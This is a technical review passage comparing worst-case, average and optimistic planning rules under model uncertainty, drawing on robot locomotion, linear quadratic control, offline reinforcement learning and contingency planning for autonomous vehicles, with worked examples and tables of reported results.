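(A Gym score of 1 equals the return of an older algorithm. The other scores are returns divided by 1,000.)

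Planning with the mean lowered the score by about a fifth on Gym and a third on the humanoid with hands. It made almost no difference on the DeepMind Control Suite, where no episode ends early. The small effect on the humanoid without hands suggests that early endings do not fully explain the difference. Chang and colleagues also point to the larger number of variables the robot has to control when it has hands.

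Chang and colleagues trace the benefit to how the value networks learn. The robot gathers its data by searching, but the networks learn the value of actions that the policy would choose. The networks therefore have to judge actions that the robot has rarely tried, which they tend to overrate. Adding search to an earlier system that took the minimum of only two value networks lowered its Gym score from 1.46 to 0.67.

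A larger ensemble did not make these robots much more cautious. Using 20 value networks instead of ten changed the score by 0.05 or less on every set of tasks. The minimum falls only slowly as the ensemble grows. Even if the networks' errors were independent, the minimum of 20 would be only about a third of a standard deviation below the minimum of ten.

Evers and colleagues found the same division between tasks when they made the training targets more pessimistic, using a penalty equivalent to about 3.5 standard deviations of the individual estimates. The penalty helped in tasks where an episode can end early but not in the others, including one in which the humanoid crawls.

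Caution is more useful when a failure ends the episode early. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and its planner overrates a fast stride that makes it fall at step 100. If the fall ends the episode, the robot loses 900 points, while a cautious gait that earns 10% fewer points per step would lose only 100. If the robot can get up again after 20 steps, the fall loses it only 20 points, so the cautious gait earns less overall.

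Tasks in which a fall ends the episode are the most like driving, because a collision also ends a car's trip. But return does not measure conservatism separately. A robot can earn the same return by walking slowly to the end of an episode or by walking fast and falling halfway, so we cannot tell from the scores how much using the minimum slowed the robot.

### Penalising disagreement while acting

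Evers and colleagues found that pessimism helped in training, then also applied the same penalty when the robot acted. This brought no further improvement on four humanoid tasks.

Their account of the training step may explain why the penalty was useful for the training targets but redundant while acting. The system replans from recorded situations and trains its policy to copy the new plans. The robot never carries these plans out, so there are no results to show which ones the networks overrated, but a penalty can stop the policy from copying the overrated ones. When the robot does act on an overrated plan, the networks can learn from the result. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chang and colleagues' robot also learned from its actions, and the minimum still helped it while planning.

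In their tests on frozen candidates, Lu and colleagues also added a disagreement penalty to the average cost. Larger penalties led to worse choices:

| Weight of the penalty, $\beta$ | Better than a single model | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 16 of 18 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 14 of 18 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 12 of 18 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 11 of 18 | 0.7% |

The disagreement penalty did better than the plain average in a closed-loop test on PushT, reversing the earlier order. In this test, the robot acted, observed the result and planned again. It succeeded in 92.0% of scenes with a penalty of $\beta=1$ and in 90.8% with the plain average. Single models averaged 89.6%, and one model with three times as many candidate plans reached 89.3%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from considering more plans.

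Lu and colleagues suggest that the disagreement penalty helps during replanning, but the evidence is very weak. The penalty's advantage over the plain average comes to three of 250 scenes. Even if it turned three failures into successes and no successes into failures, chance would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The comparison also covered only one task.

Zhang and colleagues tested a disagreement penalty over many more episodes, 5,000 per setting. They measured disagreement using dropout in a single network rather than separately trained models. The strongest penalty raised success by 3.3 percentage points on Reacher, an arm-reaching task, and lowered it by 13.4 points on TwoRoom, a navigation task. On PushT, a weak penalty raised success by 1.4 points and a strong one lowered it by 4.5 points. The right penalty weight therefore depended on the task, and an engineer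 would need to test on that task to find it.

### Trying a plan to gain information

When a robot learns only from its own actions, cautious planning can leave errors in its model uncorrected. If the model wrongly predicts that pushing a block from the left will fail, the robot never pushes from the left and never gets the data that would correct the model. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, tested the opposite approach on robots whose camera images differed from those in training.

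Their robot updates its model after each action. The ordinary update reduces the error in predicting what the robot has just observed. The optimistic update adds a second term:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, and $\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}$ is the average cost that the model predicts for the planner's candidate plans. Reducing the total pushes the model towards predicting that its plans will reach the goal, while the prediction error keeps it consistent with recent observations. A negative $\alpha$ makes the update pessimistic. The table gives success rates with darkened images, over 150 attempts at each task.

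| Update | PushT | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 32.7% | 60.7% |
| Prediction error only | 44.7% | 70.7% |
| Optimistic | 76.0% | 75.3% |

The pessimistic term did harm even with a tenth of the optimistic term's weight. Across eight sets of unfamiliar conditions, the optimistic update raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over a model that never changed, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary update. However, both updates lowered success in TwoRoom.

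Mete and colleagues explain that an optimistic plan either reaches the goal or produces data that corrects the model. In Reacher, the optimistic model became more accurate about a successful route the robot had never taken. In PushT, the two models were about equally accurate on such a route, so better predictions may not explain all of the gain.

This experiment used a single model, so it does not compare rules for combining an ensemble. Mistakes also had little consequence, because the robot could replan up to 30 times and succeeded if it reached the goal at any point before that limit.

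Optimism is much less useful when the model can't learn. Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed and rewarded disagreement instead of penalising it. At the two largest weights, this lowered success in all four tasks, by 3.5 to 78 percentage points. The robot chose uncertain plans but could not use what it saw to improve its predictions.

They also tested a robot on goals in one corner of TwoRoom after removing every training episode that entered that corner. The fixed model succeeded in 37.2% of attempts, compared with 87.2% for a model trained on the same amount of data that included the corner. Learning during the task raised success to 56.0%. Part of that rise came from updating itself, since updates with shuffled data reached 46.4%. A disagreement penalty with a fixed model did not reliably help, which is unsurprising because a planner that avoids unfamiliar places can't reach a goal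 inside one.

An older proposal treats the two types of uncertainty in opposite ways. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, reward a plan for model uncertainty, because trying the plan reduces it, and penalise the plan for outcome uncertainty, because no amount of experience will remove it. With the sums running over the steps of the plan, the planner minimises

$$\text{expected cost}-w_{\text{model}}\sum_t\sigma_{\text{model},t}+w_{\text{outcome}}\sum_t\sigma_{\text{outcome},t}.$$

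The planner measures the two in the usual way, by the ensemble's disagreement and by the spread within each model's predictions.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested a planner that rewards model uncertainty and penalises outcome uncertainty in a maze where three bridges cross a pool of lava. The shortest bridge has random gusts of wind, the longest has walls, and the third has neither. The reward led the agent to explore much more of the maze and gather the data it needed to learn where the wind blows, whereas without it the agent stopped exploring after finding one route. When the planner then ignored outcome uncertainty, it sometimes took the windy bridge and succeeded in 58% of 50 runs. Penalising outcome uncertainty raised success to as much as 96%, but too large a penalty made the agent move slowly.

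Vlastelica and colleagues restrict the method's optimism by adding a separate large penalty when the predicted chance of entering a forbidden area exceeds a set limit. That prediction includes both types of uncertainty. Such a limit matters more on a road than in the maze, where falling into the lava means only a failed attempt. A car that entered a roundabout to find out which of its models was right could hit someone before it had learned anything. If a system can learn only from existing recordings, trying a risky plan brings it no new data, so the case for optimism no longer applies.

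## Linear control and learning from fixed data: what has been proved

In the simulated tasks, caution helped some robots and hurt others, and engineers could find out which only by testing. For two simpler problems, researchers have proved limits on how much performance each rule can lose. One is controlling a system whose motion follows linear equations that engineers know only approximately. The other is using a fixed set of recordings to choose actions, without being able to try any out.

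### Three controllers for a drifting car

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem in control engineering. The system's next state is a weighted sum of its current state and the control action, plus noise, and the cost adds up the squares of the state and the action. A car that drifts in its lane gives a one-line example:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost per step}=0.001\,x_t^2+u_t^2.$$

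Here $x_t$ is the distance from the centre of the lane, $u_t$ is the steering correction and $w_t$ is a random gust. If $a=1.01$, an uncorrected offset grows by 1% per step. The best controller removes a fixed fraction $k$ of the offset at each step (4.2% when $a=1.01$), which multiplies the offset by $a-k$. If $a-k$ is 1 or more, the car never settles and its long-run cost is infinite.

Suppose engineers estimate $a$ as 0.95, with a possible error of 0.06 either way. They could treat 0.95 as exact, which is called certainty equivalence. They could minimise the average cost across three equally likely models, with $a$ at 0.89, 0.95 and 1.01. Or they could minimise the highest cost that any value of $a$ in the range would give. The table compares each controller with one that knows the true $a$.

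| Rule | Correction per step | Extra cost if $a=0.95$ | Extra cost if $a=1.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 0.9% | 0% | infinite |
| Average over three models | 3.4% | 41% | 4% |
| Worst case | 4.2% | 68% | 0% |

With $a=0.95$ the offset would shrink without steering, so the first controller barely steers. If $a$ is really 1.01, the offset grows by about 0.1% per step under this controller.

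The first rule plans for a single model, 0.95, while the second, average-model planning, averages each plan's costs across the three models. The two are easy to confuse because the average of the three models is also 0.95. A controller that fails to stabilise any one of the models has an infinite average cost, so the second rule has to stabilise them all. Failure on one model can therefore rule out a controller, as it could when the driving planner averaged log-likelihoods, and the resulting controller is much closer to the worst-case one than to the single-estimate one. Proofs about certainty equivalence therefore do not cover averaging over an ensemble.

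Caution also makes this car steer more, not less. It pays for its safety margin in steering effort and doesn't slow down or stop.

### Loss proportional to the error or to its square

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) analyses a worst-case controller for systems with many variables. The method first runs experiments and fits the matrices $A$ and $B$, which correspond to $a$ and the weight on the action. It then estimates bounds $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ on the errors in these matrices, and looks for a controller with a low worst-case cost over every system within the bounds. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve that last step exactly, so the method minimises an upper limit on the worst-case cost, which makes it somewhat more conservative.

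If $J$ is the controller's long-run cost on the true system and $J_\star$ is the lowest possible cost, then

$$\frac{J-J_\star}{J_\star}\le 5\,(\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B\lVert K_\star\rVert)\,H,$$

where $K_\star$ is the ideal controller and $H$ is large when even that controller damps some disturbances slowly. The bound holds only while everything after the 5 is at most 1/5, so it never covers a loss of more than 100%.

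Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the single-estimate controller's loss is at most proportional to the square of the error when the error is small enough. If the constant of proportionality were 1 for both controllers, an error of 0.1 would allow a loss of up to 0.1 for the worst-case controller and 0.01 for the single-estimate controller. An error of 0.01 would allow losses of up to 0.01 and 0.0001.

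The error is squared because the ideal controller minimizes the cost, and a curve is nearly flat around its minimum. In the lane example, underestimating $a=1.01$ by 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 adds 1.7%, 7.3% and 36% to the cost, so each doubling of the error multiplies the added cost by four or five. An underestimate of 0.06 makes the cost infinite.

In fact, the worst-case controller has the smaller constant. If the single-estimate constant were 50 times larger, then at an error of 0.1 the limit would be 0.5 for the single estimate and 0.1 for the worst case. At an error of 0.01 the limits would be 0.005 and 0.01, so the single estimate would have the lower one. Mania and colleagues' bound includes a measure of the system's size raised to the fifteenth power, while the corresponding bound for the worst-case controller includes only its square. For the car this measure is about 2, and its fifteenth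 power is about 35,000. Mania and colleagues point out that a longer formula would give a tighter bound.

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of experiments. To cut the guaranteed bound on the loss tenfold, engineers need about ten times as many experiments if the controller uses the single estimate, and about a hundred times as many if it is designed for the worst case.

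These are upper limits, and the actual loss can be far smaller. In the lane example, $H$ is about 31. If engineers know the effect of steering exactly, the worst-case guarantee covers errors in $a$ of up to about 0.0065, and for an error of 0.005 it allows a loss of up to 77%. When $a$ was underestimated by that much, the single-estimate controller lost 1.7%.

### Failing with and without a warning

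Dean and colleagues tried both approaches on a simulated system much like three of these drifting cars with weak links between them, repeating the whole procedure 100 times. With data from 60 short experiments, the single-estimate controller stabilised the true system in roughly 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it succeeded, it often had a lower cost than the worst-case controllers.

An engineer cannot tell from the single-estimate calculation which repetitions will fail, though a separate stability check is possible. The worst-case method, by contrast, returns only controllers that will stabilise the true system, as long as the error bounds hold. If too little data leaves the bounds too wide, the solver reports that it has found no solution, so the engineer knows to collect more data.

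Dean and colleagues got their best results by combining the two approaches. They still required the controller to stabilise every system within the bounds, but minimised the cost under the best estimate instead of minimising an upper limit on the worst-case cost. These controllers did nearly ten times better than the ones that minimised the worst-case limit. Mania and colleagues explain that once the estimation error is small, the stability requirement no longer rules out the single-estimate controller, so the method in effect returns that controller. In this experiment, worst-case reasoning worked better for ruling out unacceptable controllers than for choosing among the acceptable ones. The experiment covered one small system, and Dean and colleagues leave open whether the advantage is general.

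How small the error must be depends on the system. The standard LQR controller observes the full state and, when its model is right, tolerates fairly large errors in the strength of its corrections. If the sensors reveal only part of the state, engineers usually add a filter that estimates the rest. John Doyle showed in 1978 that this combination has no guaranteed margin of error. He gave an example of a controller that is optimal for its model but becomes unstable after an arbitrarily small change in the strength of its corrections. Mania and colleagues extend their squared-error result to systems with partial sensing. Their theorem is consistent with Doyle's result because the error it tolerates can be tiny for a fragile system.

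### Subtracting a penalty from recorded experience

The second problem is offline reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns a policy from recordings of past actions and their rewards.

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a model of what each action does and then trains a policy inside that model. For action $a$ in situation $s$, it replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

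$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on the error in the model's prediction of the next situation. A wrong prediction at one step can change the total of later rewards by only a limited amount. If $\lambda u$ is at least that amount at every step, the penalised total in the model cannot exceed the policy's true expected return.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 100 for one policy, with a total penalty of 30, and a return of 80 for another, with a total penalty of 5. The first is sure to earn at least 70 and the second at least 75, so MOPO selects the second, even though the first may earn more in reality.

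The proof needs a true upper bound on the error, which no network provides. In practice, MOPO uses the largest spread that any model in its ensemble predicts for the next situation. This spread is usually classed as a measure of uncertainty about the outcome rather than disagreement between models, so MOPO can penalize ordinary randomness. That may be one reason it scored 64.7 in a simulated currency-selling task with a randomly moving exchange rate, where Lin and colleagues' method scored 101.6.

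### A guarantee that ignores the bad actions

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain why choosing the highest estimate goes wrong. Suppose the recordings contain 100 tries of action A, with an average reward of 0.5, and one try of action B, with a reward of 1.2. If individual rewards vary by about 1, a reasonable margin of error is 0.2 for A and 2 for B. Choosing the action with the higher average means choosing B, perhaps only because its one try was lucky, which is the optimizer's curse again.

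The pessimistic rule subtracts each margin first. A gets 0.3 and B gets −0.8, so the rule picks A. Jin and colleagues apply this to tasks with many steps by subtracting a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimated value of each action at step $h$. If all the margins hold at once, the policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

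The expectation is over the situations the best policy $\pi^\star$ would encounter and the actions it would take, so a large margin for an action it never takes does not add to the limit. The recordings can therefore have large gaps, provided they cover what a good policy would do.

The proof for a single decision is short. The chosen action is worth at least its estimate minus its margin. The rule picks the action for which this difference is highest, so the difference is at least as high as it is for the best action. For the best action, the difference is at most twice that action's margin below its true value, so the loss is at most twice the best action's margin. In this example, the limit is 0.4 if A is the best action, but 4 if B is, which is too loose to guarantee much.

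When rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the recordings cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs.

### Optimism can be just as optimal

That result seems to settle the matter in favour of pessimism, but Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that it depends on how one compares rules. They study a single choice among $k$ actions, where the recordings contain $n_i$ tries of action $i$ with average reward $\hat\mu_i$. The rule picks the action with the highest

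$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

Negative values of $\alpha$ are pessimistic, zero is neutral and positive values are optimistic. With $\alpha=2$, A gets 0.7 and B gets 3.2.

Xiao and colleagues measure regret, the difference between the best action's expected reward and the chosen action's. They prove that for every $\alpha$ within a certain range on either side of zero, the rule's highest regret over all possible problems is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest any rule can achieve. All three attitudes are therefore minimax optimal up to that factor.

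The pessimist errs by avoiding B when it is the best action, and the optimist errs by choosing B when it is bad. Either mistake can be about as large as the uncertainty about B. Pessimism protects against a low reward, but regret also counts missed opportunities, so planning for the worst regret does not favour either mistake.

The rules still differ on particular problems. In simulations with 100 actions, the pessimistic rule did best when the recordings contained many tries of the best or tenth-best action, and the optimistic rule did best when they contained many tries of the worse actions and very few of the good ones. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem, even when it is compared only with minimax-optimal rules.

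One argument for pessimism is that the problems that favour it are more common. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have abundant data and the other five have almost none, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism for at least 251 of the 252 possible choices. With only two actions, pessimism and optimism each do better about half the time.

Another is to judge each loss by how hard it was to avoid. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's regret by the error in estimating the best action's value from the recordings when that action is already known. A large regret therefore counts for less when the recordings contain little information about the best action. By this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. This also reconciles the two papers, because Jin and colleagues' guarantee is similarly tight where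 the data on the best policy are good.

Recordings of competent drivers fit this criterion well because they contain many good actions and few bad ones. Pessimism then keeps the car close to what the drivers did, which makes it a poor way to discover any bad habits they had.

### The gain shrinks as the recordings grow

Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, measured how much pessimism helps with different amounts of data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point. Guo's simulated task has four actions, and one of them, usually the worst, makes up only 3% of the recordings. It therefore appears about once in 30 recorded steps and five times in 170, though the method also uses data from related tasks.

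One policy chose the action with the highest estimated value, and the other subtracted 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate before choosing. The loss in the table is the difference between the best action's true value and the chosen action's true value, averaged over 30 runs.

| Recorded steps | Loss, estimate only | Loss, pessimistic | Gain from pessimism | Rare action chosen, estimate only | Rare action chosen, pessimistic |
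|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 49% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 43% | 23% |
| 80 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 29% | 13% |
| 120 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 12% | 3% |
| 170 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 2% | 0.1% |

The gain from pessimism fell by a factor of 14, mainly because there was less loss to remove. Pessimism removed between 30% and 56% of the loss at every size, with no steady downward trend.

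Both policies came from the same pessimistic training, so the table measures only the effect of caution in the final choice. The task also favors pessimism, because the rare action is usually a bad one. Xiao and colleagues' analysis suggests that the same penalty would have made results worse if the rare action had been the best.

### Averaging over the $k$ worst models

Lin and colleagues' method compromises between the minimum and the mean. For each situation and action, it draws $N$ models from a larger pool and computes the value $q_i$ that each predicts. It then takes the $k$ lowest values and averages them with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$. If the three lowest values are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.33, the weights are 57%, 31% and 12%. The weighted average is 1.12, between the minimum of 1.0 and the plain average of 1.23.

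The method ranks the models again for every situation and action, so different models can be the worst at different steps. This is more pessimistic than using one bad model for the whole task.

Lin and colleagues tested several settings on three simulated walking or running robots, using recordings that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. A score of 100 equals the expert's performance.

| Models drawn ($N$) | Models averaged ($k$) | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
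|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 116.8 | 113.5 | 109.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |

The scores rose as the method excluded fewer models. The best setting used all five but still gave the most weight to the lowest values. When the recordings came partly from experts, mild pessimism was evidently enough. The comparison includes neither the plain mean nor the minimum, so it doesn't show whether removing the remaining pessimism would have helped.

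Replacing the weighted average with a single model from the low-scoring group reduced the score by 6 to 18 points in all 12 combinations of robot and recordings tested. This supports averaging over several low-scoring models instead of relying on one. Lin and colleagues do not say whether the single model was always the worst, so this comparison does not directly test the minimum.

### When the situation is truly unfamiliar

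The proofs for linear control assume that the error is small or at least within known bounds. Suppose the car with $a$ between 0.89 and 1.01 reaches a stretch of ice where $a$ is 1.05. Even the worst-case controller removes only 4.2% of the offset per step, so the offset still grows by almost 1% per step, and all three controllers fail.

The solver's warning would not help here. Dean and colleagues estimate the error bounds by simulating repeated experiments on the fitted system to see how much the estimates vary by chance. In their tests, these bounds were about twice the true errors, a comfortable margin under familiar conditions. But experiments on a dry road contain no information about ice, so the bounds stay narrow and the solver returns a controller as usual.

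Jin and colleagues assume that the recordings come from the same process that the policy will face. Under that assumption, the guarantee still holds when a situation is rarely recorded, but the wide margin makes it weak. If none of the situations on the best path through a roundabout were recorded, the limit on the loss can be as large as the whole range of possible returns. If the world has changed since the recordings were made, the margins may be wrong, and a situation with thousands of recordings can have a narrow margin around a false value.

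For a set of models, the corresponding assumption is that the true one is in the set. Lin and colleagues prove that their method's estimate exceeds the true return by at most

$$\frac{2\delta\gamma^2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,d_{\max}+\frac{\lambda\gamma\log k}{1-\gamma}$$

on average. Here $\delta$ is the probability that the true model is missing from the ensemble, $d_{\max}$ is how far it can then be from the nearest model kept (at most 1), $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts for less.

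With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, no policy can have a return above 100. If there is a 1% chance that the true model is missing from the pool, and it could be completely unlike the models in the pool, the first term alone is about 19,600. The term falls below 100 only when that chance is less than about 1 in 20,000. Lin and colleagues consider the assumption easy to meet with good data coverage and a large pool of models. A car at its first roundabout has no such coverage in its training data, and adding models trained on the same recordings may only repeat the same mistake.

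## Worst case for the first second, average afterwards

Guarantees for a set of models hold only if the true model is in the set. An engineer could ensure that it is by including models of everything that might happen, but in a crowd this leaves a robot nowhere to go. A pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds, so one person in the middle of a six-metre-wide corridor blocks every path.

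Once a scene is complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions of each person's movement don't solve the problem. When a group walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, the planner finds no gap even if it has everyone's exact intended path, although the group would probably make room. In one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

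If the group walks straight on in every predicted future, the worst case and the average are the same, so neither planning rule helps. Trautman changed the predictions so that people and robot make room for each other. In a study of 488 cafeteria runs, a planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version with it.

### Leaving the decision until later

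A planner can also avoid freezing by postponing part of its decision. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a junction 25 metres ahead, where a van may wait or pull out. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A single plan that is safe in both futures has to stop before the junction. But the car could hold its speed for one second, see what the van does, and then drive on or brake in the remaining 15 metres. It can wait up to 1.5 seconds before it must choose.

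This is contingency planning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such a plan as a tree with a shared trunk and a branch for each predicted future. If $u_k^b$ is the control action at step $k$ on branch $b$, the planner solves

$$\min \sum_b w_b J_b \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_k^b=u_k^{b'}\ \text{for } k<\tau,\ \text{with every branch safe.}$$

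Here $J_b$ is the cost of a branch, $w_b$ is its weight (often its probability), and $\tau$ is the step at which the car can tell two futures apart. Until then, the car must take the same actions in both. The safety condition is a worst-case rule over the predicted futures, while the cost is an average. Dean and colleagues' best linear controllers used a similar split.

The branching time is when the plan may split. If it is too early, the car commits itself before it knows enough, and if it is too late, the shared trunk must suit every future for so long that the car misses its chance to move. One branching time may not suit several road users, because their intentions become clear at different moments. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) therefore allows several. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with 16 combinations of other drivers' intentions, this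 planner overtook safely, while a version with one branching time did not finish. However, computing each new plan took a median of 2.14 seconds, and several branching times were not better in every simulated interaction.

### Choosing the length of the worst-case period

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley et al., 2026) uses both the worst-case and average rules to score each path. Its network uses camera images to predict six possible futures for the whole scene and gives each a probability $\pi_j$. The planner then samples 512 paths that the car could physically drive in the next three seconds. For each path $i$, future $j$ and time $t$, the network estimates a cost $C_{i,j,t}$ between 0 and 100. It learned in training to give higher costs to paths that hit something or left the road, so these costs reflect danger more directly than similarity to expert driving does.

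The planner combines the six costs as follows, where $T_b$ is the branching time:

$$\bar C_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\max_j C_{i,j,t}, & t\le T_b\\[4pt] \sum_j \pi_j\,C_{i,j,t}, & t>T_b\end{cases}$$

It averages the result over the three seconds, blends similar low-cost paths and picks the candidate with the lowest cost.

For example, suppose a car plans three seconds ahead and slowing down always costs 30 per second. Driving on costs 10 per second, except in one future with a 10% probability, where it costs 80 per second while the danger lasts. If the danger comes only in the first second, driving on costs an average of about 12 per second with no worst-case period and 33 with a one-second period, so the car slows down only with the one-second period. If the danger comes in the last two seconds, the average is about 15 with a one-second period and 57 with a three-second period, so the car slows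 down only with the three-second period. With a one-second period, the car therefore slows down for an unlikely danger that is close in time but not for one that is further off.

Averaging allows much bolder plans here than in robust imitative planning, because no single future can rule out a plan. Costs are capped at 100, so a future with a 1% probability can add at most one point to the average. But the maximum can be more pessimistic than any single future, for example by combining a pedestrian who steps out in one future with a van that brakes in another.

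Abouelazm and colleagues tested four branching times on nuScenes, the set of recorded drives that Filos and colleagues also used. Displacement is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

| Measure | No worst-case period (average throughout) | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds (worst case throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average collision rate | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
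| Collisions by 1 s | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Collisions by 2 s | 0.14% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.16% |
| Collisions by 3 s | 0.35% | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.37% |
| Average displacement | 0.88 m | 0.71 m | 0.76 m | 0.86 m |
| Displacement at 1 s | 0.33 m | 0.28 m | 0.30 m | 0.32 m |
| Displacement at 2 s | 0.80 m | 0.65 m | 0.69 m | 0.78 m |
| Displacement at 3 s | 1.50 m | 1.21 m | 1.28 m | 1.47 m |

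Using worst-case scoring for only the first second gave the best result in every row. Using it for all three seconds did no better than averaging throughout, with a collision rate of 0.19% compared with 0.17% for averaging. It also did slightly worse than the one-second setting within the first second, where both use the maximum. The planner chooses whole paths, so an overly pessimistic score for the third second can change what the car does in the first second.

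Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that a long worst-case period favours conservative paths even when the dangerous future is unlikely. That explains the larger displacement, but not why extra caution failed to reduce collisions. Part of the reason may be that the test is open-loop, so the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. If the plan brakes where the human driver did not, a car behind will hit it in the test, although a real driver would probably have braked.

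The collision counts are also small. The test recordings last about 50 minutes, which at two plans per second makes roughly 6,000 plans. If the rates are shares of those plans, the one-second setting had about 11 collisions by the end of the third second, and the two extremes had 21 and 22. Neighbouring plans overlap, so several of these may be the same incident. The tie between the extremes is believable, but the one-second setting's advantage over the two-second setting (about 11 collisions against 17) could easily be chance. The table also doesn't measure progress, because a plan can be far from the human's path by being either too slow or too fast.

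The experiment provides little evidence about worst-case planning over an ensemble, because its worst case is taken over one network's predictions of other road users' behaviour.

The planner cannot detect unfamiliar scenes, but Abouelazm and colleagues tested it on 465 recorded drives in Germany without further training. Its average collision rate there was 0.68%, compared with 2.73% for SparseDrive, the planner whose image-processing network it uses. But its path scoring was much less reliable there than on nuScenes. Given a safe and an unsafe candidate path, it scored the unsafe one as worse 86% of the time on nuScenes and only 63% in Germany. Abouelazm and colleagues did not vary the branching time in the German test, so the best setting for unfamiliar roads is unknown.

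### Collisions and progress in closed-loop tests

In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) counted collisions and abandoned manoeuvres. Their simulated car had to merge into a gap among three other vehicles that reacted to the traffic around them. They ran each planner on 100 random scenarios.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Mean speed (m/s) |
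|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the likeliest future | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.84 |
| One plan for the four likeliest futures | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.40 |
| Branching plan, four likeliest futures | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.76 |
| Branching plan, futures grouped into two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.17 |

The two planners without branches merged equally often, but preparing one plan for all four futures replaced six collisions with six more abandoned merges. The best branching planner had no collisions, gave up least often and drove fastest. A gap as large as 6 against 0 collisions, or 13 against 4 abandoned merges, would arise by chance roughly one time in thirty. This is fairly good evidence that a car can avoid much of the excess caution of worst-case planning if its plan allows for what it will learn later.

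Bouzidi and colleagues also show how the branching time can fail. At a busy simulated junction, their method estimated that the car needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of what other road users would do, but its preferred options stayed compatible for only 0.9 seconds. The full method replaced the faster option with a more cautious one that let the car wait, and the car completed the turn. A version that didn't check for this mismatch failed to cross safely, and the planner with one plan for all futures got stuck at the entrance.

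*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic. The planner fixes the first four seconds of a plan, generates three continuations of the scene, and chooses the path with the best average score across them. The paper compares this with ordinary scoring over four and eight seconds. Higher is better in every column.

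| Scoring method | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 seconds | 98.21 | 93.38 | 99.64 | 92.67 |
| Ordinary, 8 seconds | 98.73 | 95.20 | 98.37 | 89.04 |
| Average over three futures, 8 seconds | 98.26 | 94.81 | 99.19 | 94.28 |

Looking twice as far ahead made the car somewhat safer but more hesitant, and it braked earlier. Averaging over three futures recovered most of the lost progress and kept most of the improvement in time to collision. It kept almost none of the reduction in collisions, which was only about half a point, or roughly six scenarios. Zhong and colleagues did not test planning for the worst of the three futures instead of the average, and no closed-loop test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the branching-time experiment.

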